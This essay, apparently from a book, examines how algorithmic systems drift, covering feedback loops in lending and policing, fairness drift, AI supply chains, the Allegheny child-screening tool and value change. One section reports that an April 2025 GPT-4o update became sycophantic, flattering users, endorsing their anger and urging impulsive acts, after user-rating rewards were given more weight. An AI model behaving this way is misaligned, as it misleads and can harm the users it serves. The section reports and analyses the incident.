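The bank had nothing to do with the rise in rents, but in other cases the model itself causes the drift. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

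In a hypothetical group of borrowers, 10 per cent would default at the ordinary interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest they pay, which adds half a point to the actual default rate. The bank first predicts 10 per cent, and 15 per cent default. It retrains its model and predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. After the next retraining, 18.75 per cent default, and the rate eventually settles at 20 per cent.

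A model that predicts 20 per cent is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Formally, let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that result from using that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) the loss, or penalty for error, on a case Z. A model θ* is stable if it has the lowest average loss of any θ on cases drawn from D(θ*). Retraining on those cases then returns the same model. A performatively optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest average loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce.

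Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The loss function supplies the other two numbers. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the least curvature the loss must have. With squared error as the loss in the bank example, γ/β equals 1, so retraining settles down as long as each point of predicted risk adds less than one point of actual risk. If it added a full point, the forecast would climb by ten points a round until it reached 100 per cent.

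Retraining can also cycle without ever settling on one model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave this way if drivers all avoid the road it predicts will be busy. The proof that retraining converges needs strong assumptions about how the loss depends on the model's parameters, and neural networks generally do not meet them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the bank uses it, which excludes rising rents and every other outside cause of drift.

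Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. In the bank example, the stable model correctly predicts that 20 per cent will default, but its average squared error is 0.16. If the model instead predicted no risk for anyone, the bank would charge no extra interest, 10 per cent would default, and the average squared error would be only 0.10. Stable and optimal models are close when predictions have little influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the data.

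Borrowers have a more basic complaint, that both definitions count prediction errors but not the harm of a default. In this example the optimal model happens to be better for them. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, the optimal model exaggerates the bias because this makes the coin more predictable. A lender in that position could reduce its errors by making risky borrowers riskier. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape their own data and still match the outcomes so closely that no practical test can tell the two apart, and it asks whether such predictors are worth having. A good record of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a performative model is harmless, since the model may have helped cause the outcomes it predicted.

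### Runaway feedback in policing

The bank at least sees what happens to everyone it lends to, but a police department that assigns patrols by forecast will mostly discover crime where it has sent them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the consequences with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and the aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

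1. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate. If she finds one, the department adds another ball of that colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

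The officer in this model has no prejudice and finds crime at the true rate wherever she goes, but the department still does not learn how the areas' crime rates compare. If the rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, any final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

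Unequal rates make the outcome worse. If the rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B's share of patrols is certain to approach 100 per cent in the very long run, although a fair split would be close to half. This happens because each pile of balls grows in proportion to its own size, and B's grows at a slightly higher rate. With rates that close and equal piles at the start, and leaving chance aside, B's pile would have to grow about thirty-billion-fold before the officer spent nine days in ten in B. The process runs faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old records.

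Ensign and colleagues ran simulations using figures for Oakland, California, compiled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with the most police records had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, but estimates of actual drug use put the daily rates at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents. When the area with the most records competed for patrols with the area that had the second most, its fair share was 56.7 per cent. Over 1,000 simulated days, with old balls gradually removed from the urn, its share rose towards 100 per cent.

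Crimes that residents report reduce the problem because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the busiest area's long-run share at about 60 per cent, which is still wrong, but only by about three percentage points. However, when they simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting product that the Los Angeles police then used, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in its data.

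Their correction discards records in proportion to how often the police visit each area. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, and over 1,000 days the officer spends 900 in A and 100 in B. If she finds a crime on one day in ten, she records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps each record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols, so it keeps 10 per cent of A's records and 90 per cent of B's. That leaves 9 from each, and the forecast no longer favours A. In the urn model, the department draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if the two colours differ. Because the correction changes only the data going in, a department could apply it to PredPol without access to its code. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's forecasts swung wildly without the correction. With it, they stayed around the right share, though still noisy.

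These results come from simulations that took only their starting numbers from Oakland. The "true" crime rates are estimates of drug use. The model has two areas, and patrols do not deter crime. Its most important assumption is that officers discover crime and residents report it at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is uneven and that their correction might then fail. If officers search people more aggressively in one area, for example, discarding records according to the number of visits will not remove the excess. The simulations still show that feedback alone can distort the records, even when officers are unbiased and the code has no errors. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, conclude that testing only the forecasting algorithm would miss the problem, because it begins with earlier decisions about where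 to watch for crime.

### Fairness drift in surgical risk models

The evidence on how fairness changes over time is better in medicine. Davis and colleagues built models that predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They based the design on a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for over a decade. They trained the models on 2013 operations at Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them quarterly on nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The population changed during this time, with women's share of operations rising from 7.6 to 11.5 per cent and the readmission rate falling from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent.

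The researchers left one copy of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its calibration deteriorated for patients as a whole. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 10 per cent of the patients it gives a 10 per cent risk suffer the complication. Accuracy is the share of patients the model puts on the correct side of a cut-off between high and low risk.

| Model and gap between groups | Original model | Updated model |
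|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

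In the last row, the gap between men and women closed under the original model because its calibration got worse for men and held steady for women. The update brought the gap back because it mainly repaired calibration for men, who made up most of the data. Someone watching only the gap would have thought the update made the model less fair and preferred the original, even though the narrower gap did not benefit women.

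Accuracy can also be misleading. At the start, all three models classified women more accurately than men, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, but the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of the women who went on to have the complication than of the men who did. A missed pneumonia probably matters more to a patient than the model's overall accuracy.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. No surgeon relied on these models. The updates only rescaled the predicted risks, so the study doesn't show what full retraining would have done. It is still good evidence that fairness drifts and that routine updates do not reliably restore it.

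### Fairness drift in a property tax

Liu studied a system in actual use, the Cook County assessor's valuation of homes. The assessor estimates the value of every home, and the owner's tax bill depends on the estimate. The office revalues Chicago, the northern suburbs and the southern suburbs in turn, one each year, so every estimate stays in force for three years while house prices move. For a long time the office had overvalued cheap homes relative to their sale prices, so their owners paid a higher effective tax rate. The office introduced a new machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

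Liu measured unfairness by the slope of the ratio of assessed value to sale price against sale price, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of zero is fair, and a negative slope means that cheap homes are assessed too high relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017, which means that the assessed share of the sale price was about 58 per cent higher for a $200,000 home than for a $543,000 one. While the 2017 estimates were still in force, the slope shrank to −0.38, reducing the difference to about 46 per cent. The assessor had changed nothing, but prices had risen faster in the cheap neighbourhoods, so the frozen estimates there were no longer as high relative to prices. Drift can therefore make a system fairer, and in this case its direction was predictable from house prices alone.

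When the new model arrived in 2023, it had no detectable effect on the slope in the southern suburbs, partly because some of the unfairness had already gone. The model had also learned from a boom that stalled that year in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, so its new estimates were too high there. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model valued homes there too low. It still removed about half of the unfairness in Chicago, where the slope had been −0.43, worth roughly $660 a year to the owner of a $200,000 home in Liu's illustration. The northern suburbs had little unfairness to correct, and their slope hardly changed.

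The model would have seemed a success to an evaluator who looked only at Chicago, and pointless to one who looked only at the southern suburbs. The evidence for a causal effect in Chicago is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because there are only three areas to compare and the result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only one of Liu's two main specifications. The new model also came with better data and, in Chicago in 2021 only, an extra adjustment that the office had designed to prevent this kind of unfairness. The drift under frozen estimates is easier to accept, because prices changed while the estimates stayed fixed.

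### When retraining restores fairness

Retraining on recent data is the standard response to drift, and it can work if the new data describe every group well and the near future resembles them. In the southern suburbs, the near future did not resemble the recent data. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for detecting such changes, recommends that operators act when a new period begins. The operator can switch to a model built for that period, recalibrate the old one, or validate it again before unrestricted use. These steps protect a small group only if someone checks the results for that group separately. Davis and colleagues think this will probably require new updating methods.

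Recent data also arrive late, as a bank may wait years to learn who defaults. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for acting sooner, which estimates each group's new base rate of default from the applications alone, corrects the risk scores to match and sets new cut-offs that equalise refusal rates. It worked in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, but it assumes that defaulters' applications look as they did before. If employers have switched to short contracts and the applications now mean something different, the method will count that change as a change in the base rate and adjust the scores wrongly.

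More data will not help if the model's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. The bank cannot observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid. If it wrongly turns away applicants with short contracts, few or none of them will appear in next year's repayment records, and a retrained model may well refuse them again. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its model rejects and give their results extra weight, much as Ensign and colleagues' correction does for records from the area that police seldom visit. Some of those borrowers will default, which costs the bank money and leaves them with a debt they cannot pay.

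## How new actors and changing motives alter what a system does

A bank can lend to a random sample of rejected applicants only if it controls its own lending system. Many organisations instead rent AI from other companies over the internet, and those companies rent parts of it from others. If the bank does this, a firm it has never dealt with can change how its applicants fare.

### One AI service, from data to applicant

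Suppose the bank adds a chat assistant that helps people apply for loans and writes a summary of each conversation for the loan officers. A data supplier collects text and pays workers to label answers as good or bad. A developer uses this data to train a language model. A software firm, the deployer, builds the assistant around the model and sells it to banks. The bank operates the assistant. The applicant talks to it and gets a loan or a refusal.

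*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes arrangements like this, in which data flows link several organisations and none controls the whole. Its analysis applies to the bank's assistant roughly as follows.

| Actor | Can change | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which examples go in and how workers label them | The developer's order | The products that use the model |
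| Model developer | The model and its terms of use, for all customers at once | Its own training and test results | What the bank does with the answers |
| Deployer (the software firm) | The choice of model; the assistant's functions and instructions | Its own product and its direct customers | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Operator (the bank) | Its own instructions; what officers do with a summary | Applications and decisions | The instructions that the other firms have added |
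| Affected person (the applicant) | What they type; whether they apply or complain | The answers and the decision | Almost everything else, including who the other actors are |

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what an actor can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with, but little beyond that.

System prompts are standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt, which may alter the model's behaviour considerably, but sees only the prompt it wrote. If a software firm tells its assistant to keep answers short and a bank using it adds an instruction to explain every refused application fully, neither may be able to work out why applicants get incomplete explanations.

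Faults pass from supplier to customer more easily than knowledge about them. If a face-recognition service works badly for some groups of people, so will every product that relies on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why a warning may never reach the last firm in the supply chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Sometimes two components that work well separately create a risk together, and nobody can notice it until customers use the combination.

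Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment, on which much AI regulation relies, is arguably unsuited to such chains. An assessor would have to understand both how the developer made the model and how the bank uses it, and often nobody understands both. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the bank could send the assistant a few hundred invented applications and compare how it treats them, without knowing anything about the training. But the results would apply only to the version the bank tested.

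That version may not last long. The developer can update or withdraw the model, and the software firm can add a feature or switch to another developer. If the firm switches to a cheaper model that is just as good in English but worse in Spanish, Spanish-speaking applicants will get worse help, even though the bank's contract, instructions and lending rules stay the same. The companies involved can also vary from one use to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a service that detects a face in a video may call a second company's service to identify the person, and then a third to record the sighting and raise an alert. If nobody appears in the video, neither of the other companies takes part.

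The bank has little power to prevent such changes. A large AI provider has so many customers that it barely depends on any one of them, while a customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. Providers can therefore offer non-negotiable contracts that reserve the right to change the service and disclaim liability for what happens when people use it. European data protection law tends to treat the customer as the party in charge and the provider as merely following its instructions, which Cobbe and colleagues think is nearly the opposite of the real relationship. They made a similar complaint about the draft of the EU's AI Act, under which a firm that put a rented model to a new use could become responsible for how another firm had trained it. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, including a duty to give downstream firms documentation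 about the models.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each actor contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is sensible, but it first requires identifying the actors. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers check the identity and purposes of new customers, as banks already do, and that companies track where data go after the first step or two. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence on how these organisations relate to one another as relatively underdeveloped.

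### Measuring conflict among actors

Even with a complete map of the chain, the bank would not know how far the people and firms on it want different things. LaCroix's principals axis concerns whose interests a system serves. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measure part of this in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They define misalignment in a population, which can include both people and AI agents, as the probability that two randomly chosen members hold conflicting goals.

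For two goals that completely exclude each other, with n₁ agents holding one, n₂ holding the other and n agents in all, the probability is

2n₁n₂ / (n(n − 1))

If a share p of a large group holds one goal and everyone else holds another, the probability that two randomly chosen members hold different goals is about 2p(1 − p). A 90/10 split gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and an even split gives 0.5, the highest possible value with two goals.

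The measure can rise without anyone changing their mind. In this invented example, 100 people and firms influence the bank's lending: 90 want cautious loans and 10 want as many as possible. The bank then starts taking applications through brokers, who earn a commission on each loan.

| | Want cautious lending | Want more loans | Chance that two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the brokers | 90 | 10 | 0.18 |
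| After 80 brokers join | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| After 800 brokers have joined | 90 | 810 | 0.18 |

In the last row, misalignment is back where it began, but the share of cautious lenders has fallen from nine in ten to one in ten. A low score means that most members agree, but it doesn't measure what they agree on, which may be something the bank's regulator or applicants would reject.

In the full model, goals can conflict partially, and agents can care about a subject to different degrees. Kierans and colleagues illustrate this with a retailer, its recommender system and a customer. When she orders her weekly groceries, their goals are much the same, and misalignment is 0.09. Late at night the system prompts her to buy holiday decorations that she later returns, and misalignment for household goods is 0.42. The same three parties can therefore be well aligned on one subject and badly aligned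 on another. Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and degrees of conflict themselves, so the scores illustrate the method and don't describe a real shop.

For supply chains, the score's main weakness is that every agent has the same chance of being picked. A developer whose model runs in thousands of products counts as one agent, and so does a single applicant. A weight records how much an agent cares about a goal, but not how much the agent can do about it. If the population includes software, a company could also start a thousand copies of an AI agent with the same goal, and the score would count them as a thousand members.

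### Value-norm equilibrium

Kierans and colleagues compare actors' goals with one another but leave out the rules the actors work under. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) include these rules in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. They define an actor as a person or organisation together with the software agent that acts on its behalf. Values motivate an actor from within, while norms, such as laws, contracts and guidelines, are what others expect of it. A system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that an actor can follow the rules and act on its own values at the same time.

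When members join or leave, a system can behave differently even though its rules stay the same. Suppose a bank's loan officers support its rule that every refusal must be reviewed, because they value careful decisions. Half of them then retire, and their replacements come from a lender that prized speed. The new officers consider the review a nuisance and sign refusals without reading them. The bank still complies with its rule on paper. Ajmeri and colleagues make the related point that existing measures of compliance do not distinguish people who believe in a norm from people who fear the penalty for breaking it.

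Departures can be just as misleading. If the officers who object most to a bad rule resign, agreement among those who remain rises even though the rule has not improved.

Ajmeri and colleagues describe two ways back to equilibrium: the organisation can revise its norms, or the actors can reconsider their values. If only the organisation adjusts, it may end up changing its norms to suit every passing wish of its members, or it may need ever stricter and more complicated rules. They also want to find the tipping points at which a shift in values forces a change of rules, or at which a successful rule changes what people value. Nobody yet knows how to predict either kind. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments. The term "equilibrium" also needs care, because it would cover a system whose members had all learned to accept an unfair rule.

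They accept that some disobedience can be healthy. In their view, a single broken norm may mean nothing, but a pattern of violations is a sign that values and norms no longer match. An organisation that sees such a pattern has to decide whether its people or its rules are at fault.

### The Allegheny screening tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, faced this decision when its staff kept departing from an algorithm's advice. When someone reports to the county's hotline that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches public records on the household and estimates the likelihood that a child will later be removed from home. The screener sees this risk as a score from 1 to 20.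 If the score is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

Screeners often disagreed with the tool. Osoba and colleagues, drawing on a 2018 paper by the team that built it, called this a "pathology" of the system, in which staff overrode a more accurate model at a "higher than justified rate". They used it as evidence that improving one part of a system may not improve the whole. They added that such discretion is not necessarily bad, and that the reasons for the overrides were still under investigation.

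A technical fault later allowed researchers to judge some of the overrides. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the tool's introduction.

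The screeners used the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its arrival, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports that belonged in the highest band. When the tool displayed a highest-band warning, they investigated 66 per cent of the time, and they investigated 57 per cent of the time when that warning was a mistake.

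The screeners were much better at noticing danger that the tool had understated. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators, who do not see the scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. This is good evidence that the screeners had detected real risk.

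The evidence about false alarms is weaker. A fall from 66 to 57 per cent means screeners still sent an investigator to most of the families the tool had flagged by mistake. The study's "correct" score is also only the one the tool would have displayed without the fault, and that score can be wrong too.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners caught errors partly because they could still look at the original records and partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. It is not known whether people hired later would do as well. If not, the county could lose this protection through ordinary staff turnover, even if the tool and the rules stayed the same.

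### Did the overrides make screening fairer?

In Allegheny County, about half of the reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5 per cent of residents are Black. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Its main finding was that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this finding with updated data from the county. A GroupLens blog post about the research (2022), with the same title as the first paper, gives an example that suggests how the screeners reduced the disparities. One worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused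 drugs, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared screening before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found a slight change in the same direction over a shorter period, but did not consider it significant.

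A smaller gap would not be an improvement if the county had achieved it by missing children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted the dismissed reports that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months. As a share of all reports, these fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Investigations that did not substantiate any allegation fell by 18 per cent for both groups.

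The two findings can both be true, because screeners and the tool together may produce smaller disparities than either would alone. But they lead to different advice about overrides. Cheng's team gives reasons to protect screeners' discretion, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest improvement where the county had restricted it. In the highest band, where a screener needs approval not to investigate, the gap shrank by 6 points, or 65 per cent, and stayed smaller. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then grew again, so an evaluation after one year would have been too optimistic.

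The before-and-after study has several limitations. It assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed much the same, and the county could have been trying to reduce it in other ways. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the 2018 paper about the tool, so a replication by outsiders would be useful. An experiment elsewhere offers some independent support. In *Better Together?* (2025), researchers randomly gave some child protection workers access to a risk score, and access reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. But Black children made up only 4 per cent of the children in that system.

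An Associated Press review, which the Pulitzer Center carried in 2022, raised the concern that tools like Allegheny's could be unreliable and entrench racial disparities. Later evidence makes it less likely that Allegheny's tool entrenches disparities, but an agency that copies the software without the records system, supervisors or experienced staff may not get the same result.

The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how well such a system works. The county would have done harm by stopping its screeners from correcting understated risks, and might have done so by removing the need for approval in the highest band. It had to look at which scores people overrode and what happened to the children afterwards.

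### When people adapt to a score

The screeners and the county wanted roughly the same thing. A system's subjects may want something else, and the system can itself give them a new reason to act. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Strategic Classification*. In their model, a decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then decides whether to alter the information that the rule uses. A person with features x presents the features x′ that maximise

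f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the benefit of the resulting decision and c(x, x′) is the cost of appearing to have x′ when one really has x.

Suppose a bank accepts everyone with a score of at least 60, because applicants with lower scores tend to default. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant. She can raise her score by a point for $100, for instance by borrowing money for a few days so that her bank statement shows a high balance, which doesn't make her any more able to repay. She will buy up to ten points, so anyone whose honest score is 50 or more can get a loan.

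| Honest score | Bank's cut-off is 60 | Bank's cut-off is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Pays $500 and gets the loan | Would have to pay $1,500, so gives up |
| 65 | Gets the loan without paying | Pays $500 and gets the loan |
| 75 | Gets the loan without paying | Gets the loan without paying |

Raising the cut-off to 70 means the bank again accepts the people it wanted. Hardt and colleagues show that, for some kinds of cost, a decision-maker can calculate a rule that comes as close as it likes to the best accuracy possible when people game the rule. But the applicant with an honest score of 65, who was always a good risk, now has to spend $500 to look like a better one.

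The new cut-off can also be unfair. A point might cost $200 in a poorer district, where it is harder to borrow money for a few days. Applicants there will buy at most five points, so the bank turns away someone with an honest score of 62, while someone with the same score in the richer district pays $800 and gets the loan. The bank has broken its promise to refuse the same share of reliable applicants in both districts, even though it applies one cut-off to everyone and its model may be as accurate as the circumstances allow.

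A cluster of applicants just above the bank's cut-off is evidence that people are responding to the rule, but the bank does not yet know how. Some may have borrowed money for a few days to raise their scores, while others may have paid off debts, which also makes them safer borrowers. Repayment records can help to separate the two groups, because borrowing money for a few days does not make repayment more likely. The bank should be slow to assume bad faith before it has those records, because a tougher cut-off would also punish people who had done what it hoped for.

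### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can change a system's behaviour by changing whose approval it is trained to win. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts and anger, and encouraging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

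OpenAI trains its models partly with a reward that combines several signals. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal rewarded such answers. According to OpenAI, the update's combined changes also weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new weighting can change which answer a system favours even if neither the users nor the designers of the primary signal change their opinion of either answer. In an invented example, a frank answer earns 8 points from the primary signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one earns 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and users have the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

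OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people could be expected to do well in it.

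OpenAI's posts are good evidence that the company gave users' immediate reactions more influence and put favourable numbers ahead of its testers' doubts. They are not evidence that it wanted a flattering chatbot to bring users back more often. The quick withdrawal counts somewhat against that motive, although public complaints gave the company another reason to act. The posts are also OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot check how much each signal contributed. The remedy, a test for sycophancy that can block a release, is useful whether the company was careless or greedy.

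### Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026

A developer can also change the rules it set for itself. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and on regular risk reports.

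Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others with weaker protections carried on and set the pace. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The objection to the revision is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind or ahead, because that is when a company has much to lose by pausing. If it drops the pledge under those conditions, it has kept the pledge only while it had little to lose.

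The revision clearly shows that a written commitment changed. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have paused under the old wording. It is weaker still as evidence of motive. A company that cared only about revenue would have wanted to drop the pledge, but so would one that sincerely believed pausing alone was dangerous, and Anthropic may well have had both reasons. Its behavior when it has a clear lead and inadequate safeguards would be more informative, because its stated reason for continuing would no longer apply.

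Even developers who sincerely want to pause may not do so if their rule is to pause only when they have a significant lead. Suppose two developers are level, both follow this rule, and both would prefer that both paused. Neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, and each can truthfully give the other's progress as its reason. If a third developer catches up, it becomes even harder for any of them to stop.

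## How values change, and how AI contributes to it

So far the bank's system has gone wrong because its data, suppliers or staff changed. It can also stop serving people's values because the same people come to care about something else. Some of these changes have nothing to do with AI, but others result partly from people's interactions with AI systems. These latter changes are harder to handle, because a system that adapts to what its users want may be adapting to its own influence on them.

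### Five kinds of value change

In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel noted that researchers in value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values may change once people adopt a technology. He proposed a taxonomy of such changes, and his group at Delft University of Technology has studied them since. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes five types. The table's middle column gives the paper's examples, and the last column applies each type to the bank.

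| What changes | Example | In the bank's lending system |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technology | Applicants demand explanations, which few people asked of a score before models became too complex to follow |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Studies found that the noise of wind turbines can harm the health of people nearby | Applicants tell the chat assistant that their debts make them despair, and the bank realises that its system affects mental health |
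| Priorities shift | Car designers gave more weight to protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and not only the people in the car | After many borrowers fall behind, residents rank protection from unaffordable debt above easy credit |
| A meaning shifts | People once thought of privacy as a room of one's own and now think mostly of personal data | Fairness used to mean one cut-off for everyone; residents now take it to mean equal chances for reliable applicants in both districts |
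| A specification shifts | EU law banned battery cages, so farmers had to house hens differently for the sake of the same animal welfare | The regulator keeps its idea of fairness but requires the bank to test it by age as well as by district |

In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, van de Poel (2022) gives explainability as an example of a "(somewhat) new value" in AI and describes it as a response to the opaqueness of machine learning.

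The type of change affects how much the bank has to rebuild. A new specification may require only another test. A new meaning of fairness may require different cut-offs and a way to estimate which refused applicants would have repaid. If applicants want explanations the model cannot provide, the bank may have to replace it.

But the boundaries between the types are blurred. Van der Weij and colleagues allow that the shift in car design could also count as a new specification of safety. It is also hard to judge whether a value is new. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022), the full paper behind van de Poel's summary, traces worries about exhausting the earth back to Plato and the term sustainability to German forestry in 1713. Van de Poel and Kudina still count sustainability as a new value because it became a widely shared standard only in the late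 twentieth century.

Value change is different from value conflict, in which people cannot fully have two things they value at the same time, such as easy credit and protection from debt. Value change happens over time and can even end a conflict. In the earlier example, one group wanted equal amounts of x and y, while the other cared more about y and wanted 20 of x and 80 of y. Suppose the bank sides with the first group and settles on 50 of each. If the first group then comes to care about y as much as the second does, the two groups agree, but the system is now wrong for both of them. Anyone who monitored only the level of disagreement would think things had improved.

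The bank can also mistake an old conflict for a change in values. If complaints about privacy suddenly rise, residents may care more about privacy than before, or people who always cared may have finally found somewhere to complain.

### Do moral values change, or only beliefs about them?

Many philosophers would object that the table lists changes in opinion rather than in values. Moral realists hold that values exist independently of what anyone thinks. If slavery was always wrong, its abolition brought people's beliefs closer to a value that already existed.

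In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) tests this objection on the case of the birth control pill in the Netherlands. Dutch doctors had hesitated to prescribe contraceptives because unreliable ones could lead to abortions. The pill was reliable, and a woman could take it for reasons unconnected with casual sex. By 1976, 40 per cent of Dutch women used it, and sexual morals had become much more liberal. Van de Poel accepts that people's views changed, and most likely their desires too. But he finds no obvious reason why something morally unacceptable before the pill would have become acceptable by 1976. He suggests treating value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable, which a realist can accept.

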